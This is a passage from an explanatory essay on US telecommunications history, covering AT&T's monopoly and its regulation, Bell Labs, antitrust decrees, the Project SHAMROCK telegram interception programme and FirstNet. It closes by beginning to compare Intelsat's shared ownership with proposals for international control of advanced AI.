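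Pai calls the Commitment a case of regulatory capture, in which AT&T designed a solution that suited itself and officials accepted it. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, think the Commitment slowed the return of monopoly more than most historians believe. They put much of the blame for that return on the Postmaster General, who encouraged mergers while the government ran the telephones in 1918 and 1919. The purchase figures support Janson and Yoo on the first few years, but Pai has the better case on what followed, because the government relaxed the ban and then dropped it.

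Governments could have preserved competition by requiring rival networks to connect on equal terms, which Los Angeles voters supported in 1915 by 63,194 to 14,921. Vail objected that this would let small companies profit from a network that AT&T had built. His complaint about who should pay for the network was fair, but a suitable connection charge could have dealt with it. City governments and business groups mostly settled for mergers instead, and AT&T's share of American telephones grew from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939.

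The Communications Act of 1934 completed the arrangement by creating the FCC and giving it authority over interstate telephone service, while state commissions continued to regulate local service. As common carriers, telephone companies had to publish their prices and keep them "just and reasonable". Congress did not give AT&T an exclusive right, although Pai describes the Act as official approval of the monopoly in exchange for full price regulation. The monopoly rested on the networks AT&T had bought and on its power to refuse connections, so the FCC and the courts were later able to weaken it without a new law.

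### A fixed return on capital

Regulators had to decide what price was reasonable, and they usually did this through rate-of-return regulation. They added up the company's running costs and the yearly wear on its equipment, then allowed a fixed percentage of profit on the rate base, which is the money invested in equipment and buildings.

The method stops a monopoly from charging whatever it likes, but it can reward waste. Suppose a regulator allows a return of 8 percent, while investors would accept 6 percent. The company can either keep an old telephone exchange working for $6 million a year in wages and parts, or spend $100 million on a new one that lasts 25 years, needs no repairs and gives the same service.

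| First year ($ million) | Repair the old exchange | Buy a new exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and parts | 6 | 0 |
| Wear on the equipment (100 ÷ 25) | 0 | 4 |
| Allowed profit (8% of 100) | 0 | 8 |
| **Total that customers pay** | **6** | **12** |
| Profit that investors needed (6% of 100) | 0 | 6 |
| **Extra gain for shareholders** | **0** | **2** |

The allowed profit shrinks each year as the exchange wears out. Even so, customers would pay $204 million over 25 years for the new exchange, compared with $150 million for the repairs. Shareholders would get $26 million more than they needed to make the investment worthwhile, so the company has a reason to choose the more expensive option. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962.

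The incentive disappears if the allowed return is no higher than investors require, and regulators can refuse to count a wasteful purchase. They also review prices only from time to time, so a company that cuts its costs can keep the savings until the next review. These limits weakened the effect in practice, but it was still a recognised problem in the 1970s. *A Review of International Telecommunications Industry Issues, Structure, and Regulatory Problems* (Cole, O'Rorke and colleagues, 1977) listed rate-base regulation among the industry's current problems and covered a proposal to leave submarine cables out of the rate base.

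AT&T's structure made regulation harder. Its local companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, which AT&T also owned. If Western Electric overcharged, it profited from the sale, and the inflated price went into the local company's rate base. State commissions had struggled to get information about such dealings, according to History of Computer Communications.

### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

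AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which began work in 1925. Local telephone companies paid AT&T a percentage of their revenue as a licence fee, which helped pay for research. Western Electric paid for much of the work on new products and recovered the cost through its equipment prices. Regulators generally accepted the licence fee and the equipment prices as costs of telephone service, so most of the money came from people making calls.

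Unlike the exchange in the example, most research was a running cost, which AT&T could recover but which earned no extra return by itself. Regulation therefore made research safe but not especially profitable, although a discovery that led to new equipment could later enlarge the rate base.

The monopoly also gave AT&T a reason to be patient with research. A company with strong competitors may fund a discovery that others profit from. AT&T owned the local lines, the long-distance lines and the factory, so it could probably use an improvement in almost any part of the network. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) explains that nobody knew in 1925 which sciences would matter for telephones. Bell Labs studied subjects as distant as metallurgy and physiology, assuming the results would eventually help some part of the system.

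The laboratory had 6,000 employees in 1950. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of all those in the country. By 1965 it had 15,000 employees. From 1966 to 1982, the Bell System (AT&T and the companies it controlled) spent 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on research and development, a share small enough that few customers would have noticed it.

Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 and the silicon solar cell in 1954. They also developed the Unix operating system and information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message can carry. Work there has earned nine Nobel Prizes.

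### What AT&T kept out

AT&T was much less interested in inventions that might disturb the telephone business. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, report that managers kept it secret because they thought customers would make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them. It was not necessarily suppressing the rest, since broad research always produces ideas that lead nowhere, but other companies could not try those ideas without a licence.

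Cellular telephones are a less clear case. Bell Labs engineers described the idea in 1947, but the first commercial network in the United States did not open until 1983. AT&T was not solely to blame for the delay, because the FCC was slow to make radio frequencies available.

AT&T also forbade customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. The FCC upheld AT&T's ban on it, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956. The FCC went further in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to the telephone network. It struck down the general ban and allowed attachments that did not harm the network. AT&T responded by requiring its own protective device between the network and other companies' equipment. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement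 with a system for registering safe equipment.

AT&T's concern was reasonable, because faulty equipment can send dangerous voltages down a line or interfere with other calls, but a plastic cup could do neither. The registration system also showed that someone other than AT&T could check equipment for safety, and the FCC could have arranged such checks decades earlier.

### The 1949 suit and the Defense Department

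On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. The government wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies, make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bids, and require AT&T to license its patents at reasonable prices.

The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for weapons research, took AT&T's side. With its support, AT&T got the case frozen in 1952 on the grounds that the company was needed for the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T asked the government to drop the suit. Attorney General Herbert Brownell instead invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in June 1954 whose only major item was patent licensing. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating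 Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

The two sides settled through a consent decree on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to accept two important limits:

- It had to license all its existing patents without charge. There were 7,820 of them, about 1.3 percent of all US patents in force. Companies could also license its later patents, at reasonable prices. RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse did not get the free licences because they already had agreements to share patents with AT&T.
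- It had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The Kingsbury Commitment had contained no such limit, and AT&T had since moved into radio and film sound.

Investors seem to have thought AT&T did well. Its shares gained about 11 percent relative to comparable companies in early 1954, probably as news of the talks spread, and the decree had little further effect on their price. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. Stanley Barnes, who had handled the case, replied that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and keep it from excluding other suppliers. Later evidence on patents confirms that the subcommittee was right about the equipment market.

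### What other companies did with the patents

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether AT&T's patents had been holding back other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so a patent's citations give a rough count of the later inventions that built on it. They used Bell patents from before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what AT&T chose to patent. They matched 4,533 of these with about 70,000 other patents that had the same year, field and number of citations up to 1949. Then they counted new citations by other companies.

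The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. In 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, the Bell patents began to receive more citations. The difference disappeared around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample would have expired anyway. During those years, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17 percent more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. If the effect was the same for all the patents AT&T had to open, the increase comes to roughly 1,000 citations.

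Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, while those of larger and older companies rose by about 6 percent. Before the decree, AT&T had usually charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's price, and less to companies that could offer useful patents in return. A new company had little to offer and may have found it hard to negotiate at all.

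The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry. Telephone makers could now use Bell's technology for free, but they had almost nobody to sell to, because AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. Makers of electronics and industrial machinery could use the technology and still find buyers, because AT&T did not control their customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

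Citations to Bell's patents rose by a similar amount when computer patents were left out, so the growth of computing probably doesn't explain the increase. RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse and ITT, which gained nothing from the decree because they already shared patents with AT&T, did not cite Bell patents any more often than before. This is good evidence that the free licences caused the increase, rather than a general rise in interest in Bell's patents.

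The size of the benefit is less certain. Patent examiners add some citations, and a cited patent may never become a useful product. The study's estimate that the new inventions were worth $5.7 billion is an upper limit, because it assumes none of them would have existed without the decree. But the journal version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), describes the increase in innovation as lasting, so the benefits probably continued after the original patents expired.

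### The 1984 break-up

In 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused AT&T of keeping competing long-distance companies and equipment makers off its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. The Defense Department pressed for a settlement, as it had in the 1950s, and so did the Reagan administration. This time the official in charge of the case, William Baxter, refused, and said he would litigate "to the eyeballs".

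AT&T agreed to a new consent decree on 8 January 1982. On 1 January 1984 its local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance business, and could now enter the computer industry.

The local companies quickly began buying equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

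Watzinger and Schnitzer compared US patents in fields where Bell had been active with patents in closely related fields where it had not. The two groups followed similar trends until the breakup was announced in 1982. From then until 1990, patents in Bell's fields were about 19 percent higher than expected (likely range 7 to 31 percent), or some 1,065 more each year. Most of the extra patents came from companies that had patented before, so they may have been ready to compete as soon as they had access to customers. The new patents also covered more kinds of technology, which suggests that Bell Labs had tried too few approaches.

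Changes in patent law may also explain the increase in patents. A new federal court for patent appeals opened in 1982, and software had recently become easier to patent, so companies may have filed more patents for the same amount of research. But Watzinger and Schnitzer report that telephone companies and equipment makers outside the Bell System also increased their research spending, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. When they left out software and data patents, the increase in patents was still 16 percent. Changes in patent law may account for some of the increase, but it is hard to see why they would affect Bell's fields so much more than closely related ones.

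#### Did Bell Labs suffer?

After the break-up, the companies that succeeded the Bell System filed about 24 percent fewer patents than expected, but they produced more of the most-cited patents. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes, although many people had feared that the break-up would ruin the labs.

This part of the evidence is weaker because there was only one Bell System, whereas researchers can compare hundreds of fields of technology. Watzinger and Schnitzer had to use a weighted mix of other companies to estimate what Bell would have done without the settlement, and IBM made up almost half of the mix for total patents. The government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM patented more as a result, the fall at Bell would look larger than it was.

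The study also ends in 1990, only eight years after the settlement. Basic research can take decades to pay off, and scientists who won prizes for work in the 1980s had often joined a laboratory that the monopoly had built. The study gives good reason to doubt that the break-up caused an immediate collapse, but it cannot rule out the slow decline in long-term research that many critics feared.

Break-ups are also expensive and disruptive. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) says that governments should use them only when the benefits are large and a cheaper remedy would not work. AT&T probably met that condition, because the FCC had spent decades trying to open the market by regulating AT&T's behaviour.

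### Paying for research and sharing the results

AT&T's monopoly paid for the research that produced the transistor, but AT&T did not need to control the patents to keep its research going. Bell Labs gave up the income from 7,820 patents in 1956 and still grew from 12,000 employees in 1960 to 15,000 in 1965. It also kept filing almost as many patents as its earlier share would predict, though it concentrated more on telephones, the only business AT&T could still enter.

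Free licensing did so little harm because royalties had never been the main source of research money. Telephone customers had already paid for the work, and regulators let AT&T keep charging them for more research. The decree also applied mainly to past work, since AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. A company without a protected market would have to earn back its research costs by selling products or licences. If it expected the government to give away its patents, it might do less research or keep more of its results secret.

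Telephone customers had no say in the semiconductor research they helped to pay for, which made other companies rich. This was arguably a good use of a few cents in the dollar, and compulsory licensing made it fairer by giving the public wider use of inventions it had funded. A government could have raised the same money openly through a tax, but it would have had to defend the spending every year.

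Licensing could not open the telephone market itself, because competitors there needed customers more than patents. Competitors began to gain customers with the Carterfone ruling in 1968, but gained them on a large scale only when AT&T lost its local companies. By then, inventors in other industries had been able to use Bell's older patents free of charge for almost thirty years.

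## What security duties did communications companies carry, and who checked them?

The US government has wanted communications companies to stay free of foreign control, as RCA's articles required, and in an emergency to give it priority on their networks or let it take them over. It also asked some of them to do secret weapons work and to hand over copies of customers' messages. The copying of messages was checked least, because the government that should have enforced the law was also asking the companies to risk breaking it.

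### The takeover of 1918

The strongest emergency power is to take over the whole network, which the US government has done once to its telephones and telegraphs, in 1918. Postmaster General Albert Burleson told Congress that spies might use the wires and that a strike could paralyse them. The House committee heard only three witnesses, Burleson and the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and Janson and Yoo report that all three were known to favour permanent public ownership. The House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4 after its supporters produced a letter from President Wilson.

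A congressional resolution let the President take over telegraph and telephone systems only if he thought it necessary for national security or defence, and only until a peace treaty was ratified. Wilson had promised to use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July and six days later issued a proclamation taking possession of "each and every telegraph and telephone system" in the country.

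The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' staff to carry on under their existing managers. From January 1919 a board made up only of industry executives ran operations. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, became Burleson's confidential adviser, and told him "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied" when they discussed compensation.

Under a contract approved in October 1918, the government paid AT&T's taxes, protected its dividend of eight dollars a share and accepted liability for any injuries or expenses. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed AT&T's previous rate of return and took on all the risks of running the system.

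Burleson also raised prices. In August he introduced installation charges of $5 to $15, which he justified as a way to save scarce labour and materials. After the armistice he kept the charge but cut it to $3.50. He then raised long-distance rates by 20 percent and approved higher local rates. The increases together came to about $50 million. According to the blog Purple Motes, Bell's local revenue rose by about 14 percent.

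Some of the rate increase was unavoidable, because AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919 and the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. Even with the higher rates, the system ran at a loss, and the government owed AT&T $13 million under the contract, of which AT&T forgave $4 million. But customers had lost their usual protection against high prices. State regulators won injunctions against the new rates in ten states, but the Supreme Court overturned them in June 1919, ruling that the war power covered even local telephone charges, although the fighting had stopped almost seven months earlier.

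Government control did not prevent strikes either. Telephone workers across much of New England walked out in April 1919, and Burleson replied that employees working for the government were not permitted to strike. By June the telephone companies, the state regulators and the unions all wanted the wires returned to private control. Congress passed a law returning them, and government control ended at midnight on 31 July.

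Congress had to pass that law because the time limit in its first resolution was badly chosen. The Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles, so the resolution would have let the Post Office keep the telephones until the United States made a separate peace in 1921. Public hearings and unpopular telephone bills ended the takeover sooner, because people could see who controlled the telephones and what they were paying, and could complain to Congress about both.

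### A weapons laboratory run without profit

After the Second World War, the government asked AT&T to manage Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico that developed and assembled the non-nuclear parts of atomic bombs. Officials who inspected weapons sites in 1946 and 1947 had found that the country did not have the large stockpile of bombs they thought it had. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted factory managers to turn the bomb into a weapon that soldiers could use. The University of California, which ran Sandia as part of the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted to give it up because its regents thought a university should not do ordnance work in peacetime.

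Sandia's own published history, *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), describes the negotiations. In May 1949 President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the company had an opportunity "to render an exceptional service in the national interest". The request was awkward because the Commission wanted AT&T for its combination of research and manufacturing, and the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit four months earlier to end that combination.

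Leroy Wilson asked for assurances that the government would not use the contract against AT&T in court, and he wanted the record to show that AT&T had not sought the job. Justice Department officials told the Commission that they saw no antitrust reason not to go ahead. According to Wilson's own memo, Lilienthal hinted that the department had no plan to press the suit. Nobody seems to have put such a promise in writing. Furman points out that the department later refused AT&T's request for a postponement, although the case made little progress until 1951.

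AT&T insisted on taking no profit or fee. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for making money from munitions, and Wilson did not want the same publicity. General James McCormack, who led the negotiations for the Commission, would have preferred to pay a fee so that the Commission could criticise the work and make AT&T pay for its blunders. AT&T's negotiators prevailed, and they also got a contract that required only "good industrial practice" instead of listing which costs the government would accept.

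The government reimbursed every cost except those arising from wilful misconduct or bad faith by the officers in control. It also accepted liability for injuries and damage to others, even if AT&T's people had been negligent. This was reasonable for work on atomic bombs, since no company could have insured itself against the worst accidents.

AT&T took no fee, so, as McCormack pointed out, it had no fee to lose. But it also had little to gain from expanding the work or selling Sandia unnecessary goods. Until 1983 the contract barred AT&T from benefiting from sales to the laboratory, except for communications equipment. The Commission set the security rules, decided who could patent inventions and could demand any document. Sandia Corporation, which AT&T's subsidiary set up to run the laboratory, had only $1,000 of its own. The government owned the buildings and the bank account, so if the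 Commission was unhappy, it could replace the managers without having to buy anything back.

When AT&T began managing Sandia, it supplied only 14 of the lab's 1,742 employees, mostly in senior positions. Physics Today's *To Replace AT&T at Sandia, DOE Picks Martin Marietta* reported that AT&T announced in May 1992 that it wanted to stop managing the lab. Martin Marietta took over on 1 October 1993, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*.

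There is little sign that AT&T ran the laboratory badly or used it improperly. The no-profit contract removed the usual suspicion of war profiteering, but the arrangement still gave AT&T a powerful ally in the government. The Defense Department had come to depend on AT&T and took its side in the antitrust cases of 1949 and 1974.

### Planning for emergencies after the break-up

While AT&T ran most of the network, the government could plan for a war or a disaster with one company, but after the break-up it would have to deal with many. In September 1982, eight months after AT&T agreed to the break-up, President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). A fact sheet by CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, lists the break-up as one of four reasons for creating the committee, along with the government's growing reliance on commercial networks, the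 effects of new technology, and the importance of communications for the military and disaster response.

The President appoints up to 30 senior executives to the committee, which meets four times a year. In 2024 a Microsoft vice president chaired it, and the members included executives from AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and Google Cloud. Its recommendations led to a centre where companies and officials monitor emergencies together, and to a system for deciding whose lines companies should repair first. Government and industry also meet every two months to share information about network threats.

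This is useful work, and the executives know things about their networks that officials don't. But NSTAC is poorly placed to check the companies, because its members advise on rules that would apply to their own businesses. In March 2024 it recommended ways to encourage better cybersecurity, including economic incentives, changes to liability and simpler regulation. These may be good ideas, but one would also expect the industry to ask for them.

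A government department can end an independent investigation by disbanding the committee that runs it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security disbanded its advisory committees, which ended an inquiry into a Chinese-linked hack of US telephone companies, according to GigaLaw's *DHS Terminates Probe of Chinese-Linked Hack of U.S. Telecoms*. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) still has a legal basis, because a presidential order continued it until 30 September 2027 (Federal Register, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025).

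### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram and gave copies of relevant foreign messages to military intelligence. Censorship was due to end with the war, but the Army wanted to keep getting the copies, so in August 1945 it began a programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, that lasted almost thirty years. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, thought it was probably the largest government interception programme that had ever affected Americans.

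On 18 August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies for permission to photograph foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested it would not want to be the only company that did not cooperate. ITT's president agreed, provided that the Attorney General found the programme legal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

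The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to reveal its contents, and the Army had no warrants. The executives doubted that a civilian court would accept the military lawyers' approval of the plan. They also feared that the telegraph workers' union would find out and expose them.

The Church Committee found no evidence that Attorney General Tom Clark gave the companies the assurance they wanted in 1945. ITT and Western Union had nevertheless begun to cooperate by the start of September, and RCA by 9 October.

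#### Promises instead of a law

By 1947 the companies were worried enough to demand assurances from the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the President. In December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that their help was essential to the national interest and that the government would not prosecute them. He claimed to speak for President Truman but warned that he could not bind his successors.

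Forrestal's office then tried to make the programme legal. In June 1948 it asked Congress to let agencies chosen by the President obtain foreign governments' messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate. The Defense Department did not want a public debate, and the bill apparently went no further.

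Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurances in 1949 and said that Truman and the Attorney General had approved. As far as the Church Committee could learn, the companies never asked for them again, and the programme continued for another 26 years based on what officials who had since left office had said.

| Company | What it supplied | How the government got it | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
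| RCA Global | Nearly all its international messages | Paper tape and microfilm, then magnetic tape from 1963 | 1975 |
| ITT World Communications | Nearly all its international messages | Paper tape and microfilm, then magnetic tape from about 1965 | 1975 |
| Western Union, later Western Union International | Some foreign messages, including all those to one country | Mostly microfilm | By 1972 |

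#### From foreign governments to Americans

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from communications, inherited the programme when it was created in 1952. At first its staff had to sort so much paper tape and microfilm by hand that they probably could not choose messages by content. By 1964 magnetic tape let the NSA search RCA's messages electronically and pick out telegrams that mentioned particular people. Other agencies gave the NSA a "watch list" of names, which from 1967 included American peace and Black power activists.

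In the last years of SHAMROCK, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Church Committee (1975) heard testimony that the companies had been led to believe the NSA would use only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. Nobody negotiated a new agreement when technology made much wider searches possible.

Few people were in a position to object. At the NSA, only the director, the deputy director and one manager were responsible for SHAMROCK. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed no president since Truman had known about it. At the companies, a few middle managers kept the arrangement going because they assumed someone had approved it. Some employees in Washington thought they were helping the FBI. Nobody at the companies could remember asking what the NSA did with the telegrams.

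An executive at Western Union International recalled finding a microfilm machine on the transmission room floor in about 1965. He said he demanded that the NSA put its request in writing, and the NSA then took the machine away. According to the NSA's own documents, the discovery happened in 1968 and involved a different executive. The documents do not show whether anyone removed the machine. The company stopped the remaining copying in 1972, after its officials discovered that too.

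#### How it ended

From 1966 the CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy the tapes. The CIA withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel was worried about any CIA operation inside the United States. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the program ended because the telegrams were no longer very valuable and the risk of exposure had increased.

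The Church Committee learned of the programme that same month from another inquiry's documents. The NSA did not confirm it in June, later offered to tell only the committee's two senior senators, and gave a detailed briefing in September. Senator Frank Church read the findings aloud in public on 6 November, over the government's objections. In March 1976 executives of RCA Global and Western Union International appeared at the House of Representatives' *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976). According to Democracy Now!, the Church Committee's wider investigation led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which in 1978 created a special court to approve surveillance of this kind.

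The telegraph companies served the government against their customers' interests, and they do not seem to have done so for their owners' benefit. The companies and the NSA all denied that the government had paid the companies or done them favours, and the companies said their motives were patriotic. A company can therefore be captured by the state as well as by its shareholders.

Extra government directors would probably not have helped, because the government appointing them was also the one asking for the telegrams. Useful protection had to come from people who did not want the messages, such as judges, opposition members of Congress or the companies' own lawyers. The lawyers gave the right advice in 1945, but their employers could ignore it in secret. Requiring the companies to have a written court order would have made the advice much harder to ignore in secret.

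### Checking foreign owners today

Limiting foreign shareholders, as RCA did, is fairly easy because a company knows who owns its shares. Controlling which employees can reach the network or read customers' records is harder. The US government now handles this through Team Telecom, an interagency group led by the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. When a company with foreign involvement wants a US communications licence, the group may recommend that the FCC refuse it. The group may also negotiate a security agreement, which the FCC then makes a condition of the licence, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains.

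In January 2026, the FCC settled a case with Marlink, a satellite communications provider, over its failure to comply with one of these agreements. Marlink had promised in 2022 to notify the Justice Department before giving foreign employees access to its US network or to certain customer information. Its screening was inadequate, and the FCC found that it had failed to submit 186 of the 303 foreign employees with access for vetting in time, according to Mayer Brown's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (2026). The Justice Department later approved all 186.

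Marlink agreed in a settlement to make a voluntary payment of $175,000 and follow a compliance plan for three years. The penalty was modest, but it was the first any company had paid for breaking a Team Telecom agreement. Morgan Lewis' *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC’s Expanded National Security Role* (2026) noted that the Supreme Court was about to consider whether the FCC could impose fines at all. The FCC's power over licences matters more than fines, since a communications company can't stay in business without a licence.

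Marlink's promise was specific enough for the FCC to test, and the FCC published the result. But the breach came to light through a notice that Marlink itself sent to the Justice Department in May 2024, according to Pillsbury. A company that wanted to hide foreign access would not have sent one. PolicyRisk's *FCC Forces License Holders to Reveal Foreign Adversary Ties* (2026) describes an FCC rule, due to take effect on 9 June 2026, that requires many licence holders to report control by foreign adversaries. This rule will also depend mostly on what companies report about themselves.

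### FirstNet, an emergency duty with a price

On 11 September 2001, police officers and firefighters struggled to communicate because their radios were incompatible or overloaded, or did not work inside the World Trade Center. In 2012 Congress created the FirstNet Authority, a body within the Commerce Department, to provide a national network for emergency services. In March 2017 the Authority gave AT&T a 25-year contract to build and run the network. The Congressional Research Service's *First Responder Network (FirstNet) Authority* (2026) describes this arrangement.

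AT&T received $6.5 billion and the use of 20 megahertz of radio spectrum, which it can also use for ordinary customers when emergency services don't need it. In return it must spend $40 billion over the life of the contract. If the network is crowded, emergency users can push ordinary customers off it. Governments demanded similar priority for their telegrams in the 1850s, but AT&T's terms are much more detailed. During the first five years AT&T had to meet targets for deployment dates, rural coverage and subscriber numbers before it received its payments.

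AT&T, in turn, is to pay the Authority $18 billion over 25 years, much of it for reinvestment in the network, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T to Provide Extra $2 billion for FirstNet*. Congress therefore does not have to find this money each year, but the Authority depends on income from the company it supervises. Outside checks reduce the risk from this dependence. The Commerce Department's inspector general can audit the Authority, and the FCC renewed its spectrum licence in 2023 only after deciding that the Authority had met its duties.

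The early results are good. The Authority confirmed in 2023 that AT&T had finished the first stage of construction. About 31,000 public safety agencies and organisations had subscribed by the end of 2025.

Congress also set an expiry date for the Authority's legal mandate, which it had not done for any part of the Comsat Act, and required GAO, its auditing office, to report on what should happen then. Unless Congress acts, the mandate will end on 22 February 2027. AT&T's contract runs until 2042, and the law does not name anyone else to enforce it. A better design would have made AT&T's privileges expire unless Congress renewed them, and kept the supervisor in place for as long as the contract lasted.

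On 20 April 2026, the House passed by voice vote a bill to extend the Authority, according to Legis1. The U.S. Congress' *First Responder Network Authority Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would move the deadline to 30 September 2037 and ask for advice on what to do when AT&T's contract ends. Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Staff Hoping for FirstNet Reauthorization This Year* (2026) reported that in August congressional staff still hoped to finish the reauthorization by the end of the year.

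### Depending on Starlink

FirstNet's terms were in place before anyone relied on the network, but an army already relied on Starlink, SpaceX's private satellite internet service, when governments negotiated most of its terms.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for Starlink terminals. The first arrived within days, and Ukrainian soldiers soon depended on them at the front. SpaceX and several governments shared the cost, but no charter or licence obliged the company to keep the service going. In October Musk said that SpaceX could not pay for it indefinitely, then changed his mind a day later.

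Musk later disclosed that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to switch on Starlink as far as Sevastopol, a Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His objection was reasonable, because a company should not decide whether to support an attack on another country's fleet. But refusing was also a military decision, and neither government had a procedure for making that decision itself.

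In June 2023 the US Defense Department said it had contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. A contract can specify where the service must work, who may switch it off and how much notice they must give. It protects the buyer less when the buyer has no good alternative, since the supplier can bargain hard at every renewal. Comsat depended on the US government for its launches, whereas the government now buys many of its launches from SpaceX.

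## How did Intelsat share control among countries, and could AI developers be shared the same way?

The countries that used the first commercial satellites owned them jointly through Intelsat and so had votes in its decisions, whereas Ukraine had no vote in SpaceX's decisions about Starlink. The United States kept control of Intelsat at first, but it gave its partners some power to block important decisions and promised to renegotiate within a few years. Several researchers now want governments or shareholders around the world to share control of advanced AI in a similar way. Intelsat is good evidence that countries can set up such a body quickly, but much weaker evidence that the body could contain a dangerous technology, because Intelsat's purpose was to spread its service as widely as possible.

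### Founded without a plan

The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 settled who would own Comsat but not how other countries would take part. William Gilbert Carter was then the only State Department official working full-time on international space communications. He told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*, that there was "no plan at all" behind the Act's broad promises of cooperation. When Britain and Canada asked for talks in September, some of his colleagues wanted to refuse because they had nothing to say. Carter wrote a position paper, got about fourteen agencies to approve it, and met the British and Canadians in October.

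Some State Department officials preferred a body like the United Nations, with one vote for each country. Carter thought such a body would become a debating society. The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in communications satellites and wanted credit for sharing them while the lead lasted. It therefore negotiated with a small group of allies. According to Forethought, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, two years after the Act.

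### Who could block a decision?

Governments set up Intelsat through two agreements. They signed the first themselves, and each government either signed the second, more commercial one or chose a communications organisation to sign it. Comsat signed the second agreement for the United States, and the Postmaster General signed it for Britain. The signatories to the second agreement owned the satellites jointly and sent representatives to a committee that controlled the system.

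Each signatory had a quota, which set its share of costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the US share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the first US quota as 60.1 percent, but the annex to Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0 percent. The annex's figure fits the other rules better. New members could take up to 17 percent of the total, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion, so a US quota of 61.0 percent could fall to about 50.6 percent, just above the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent that Forethought reports. A quota of 60.1 percent could have fallen below half.

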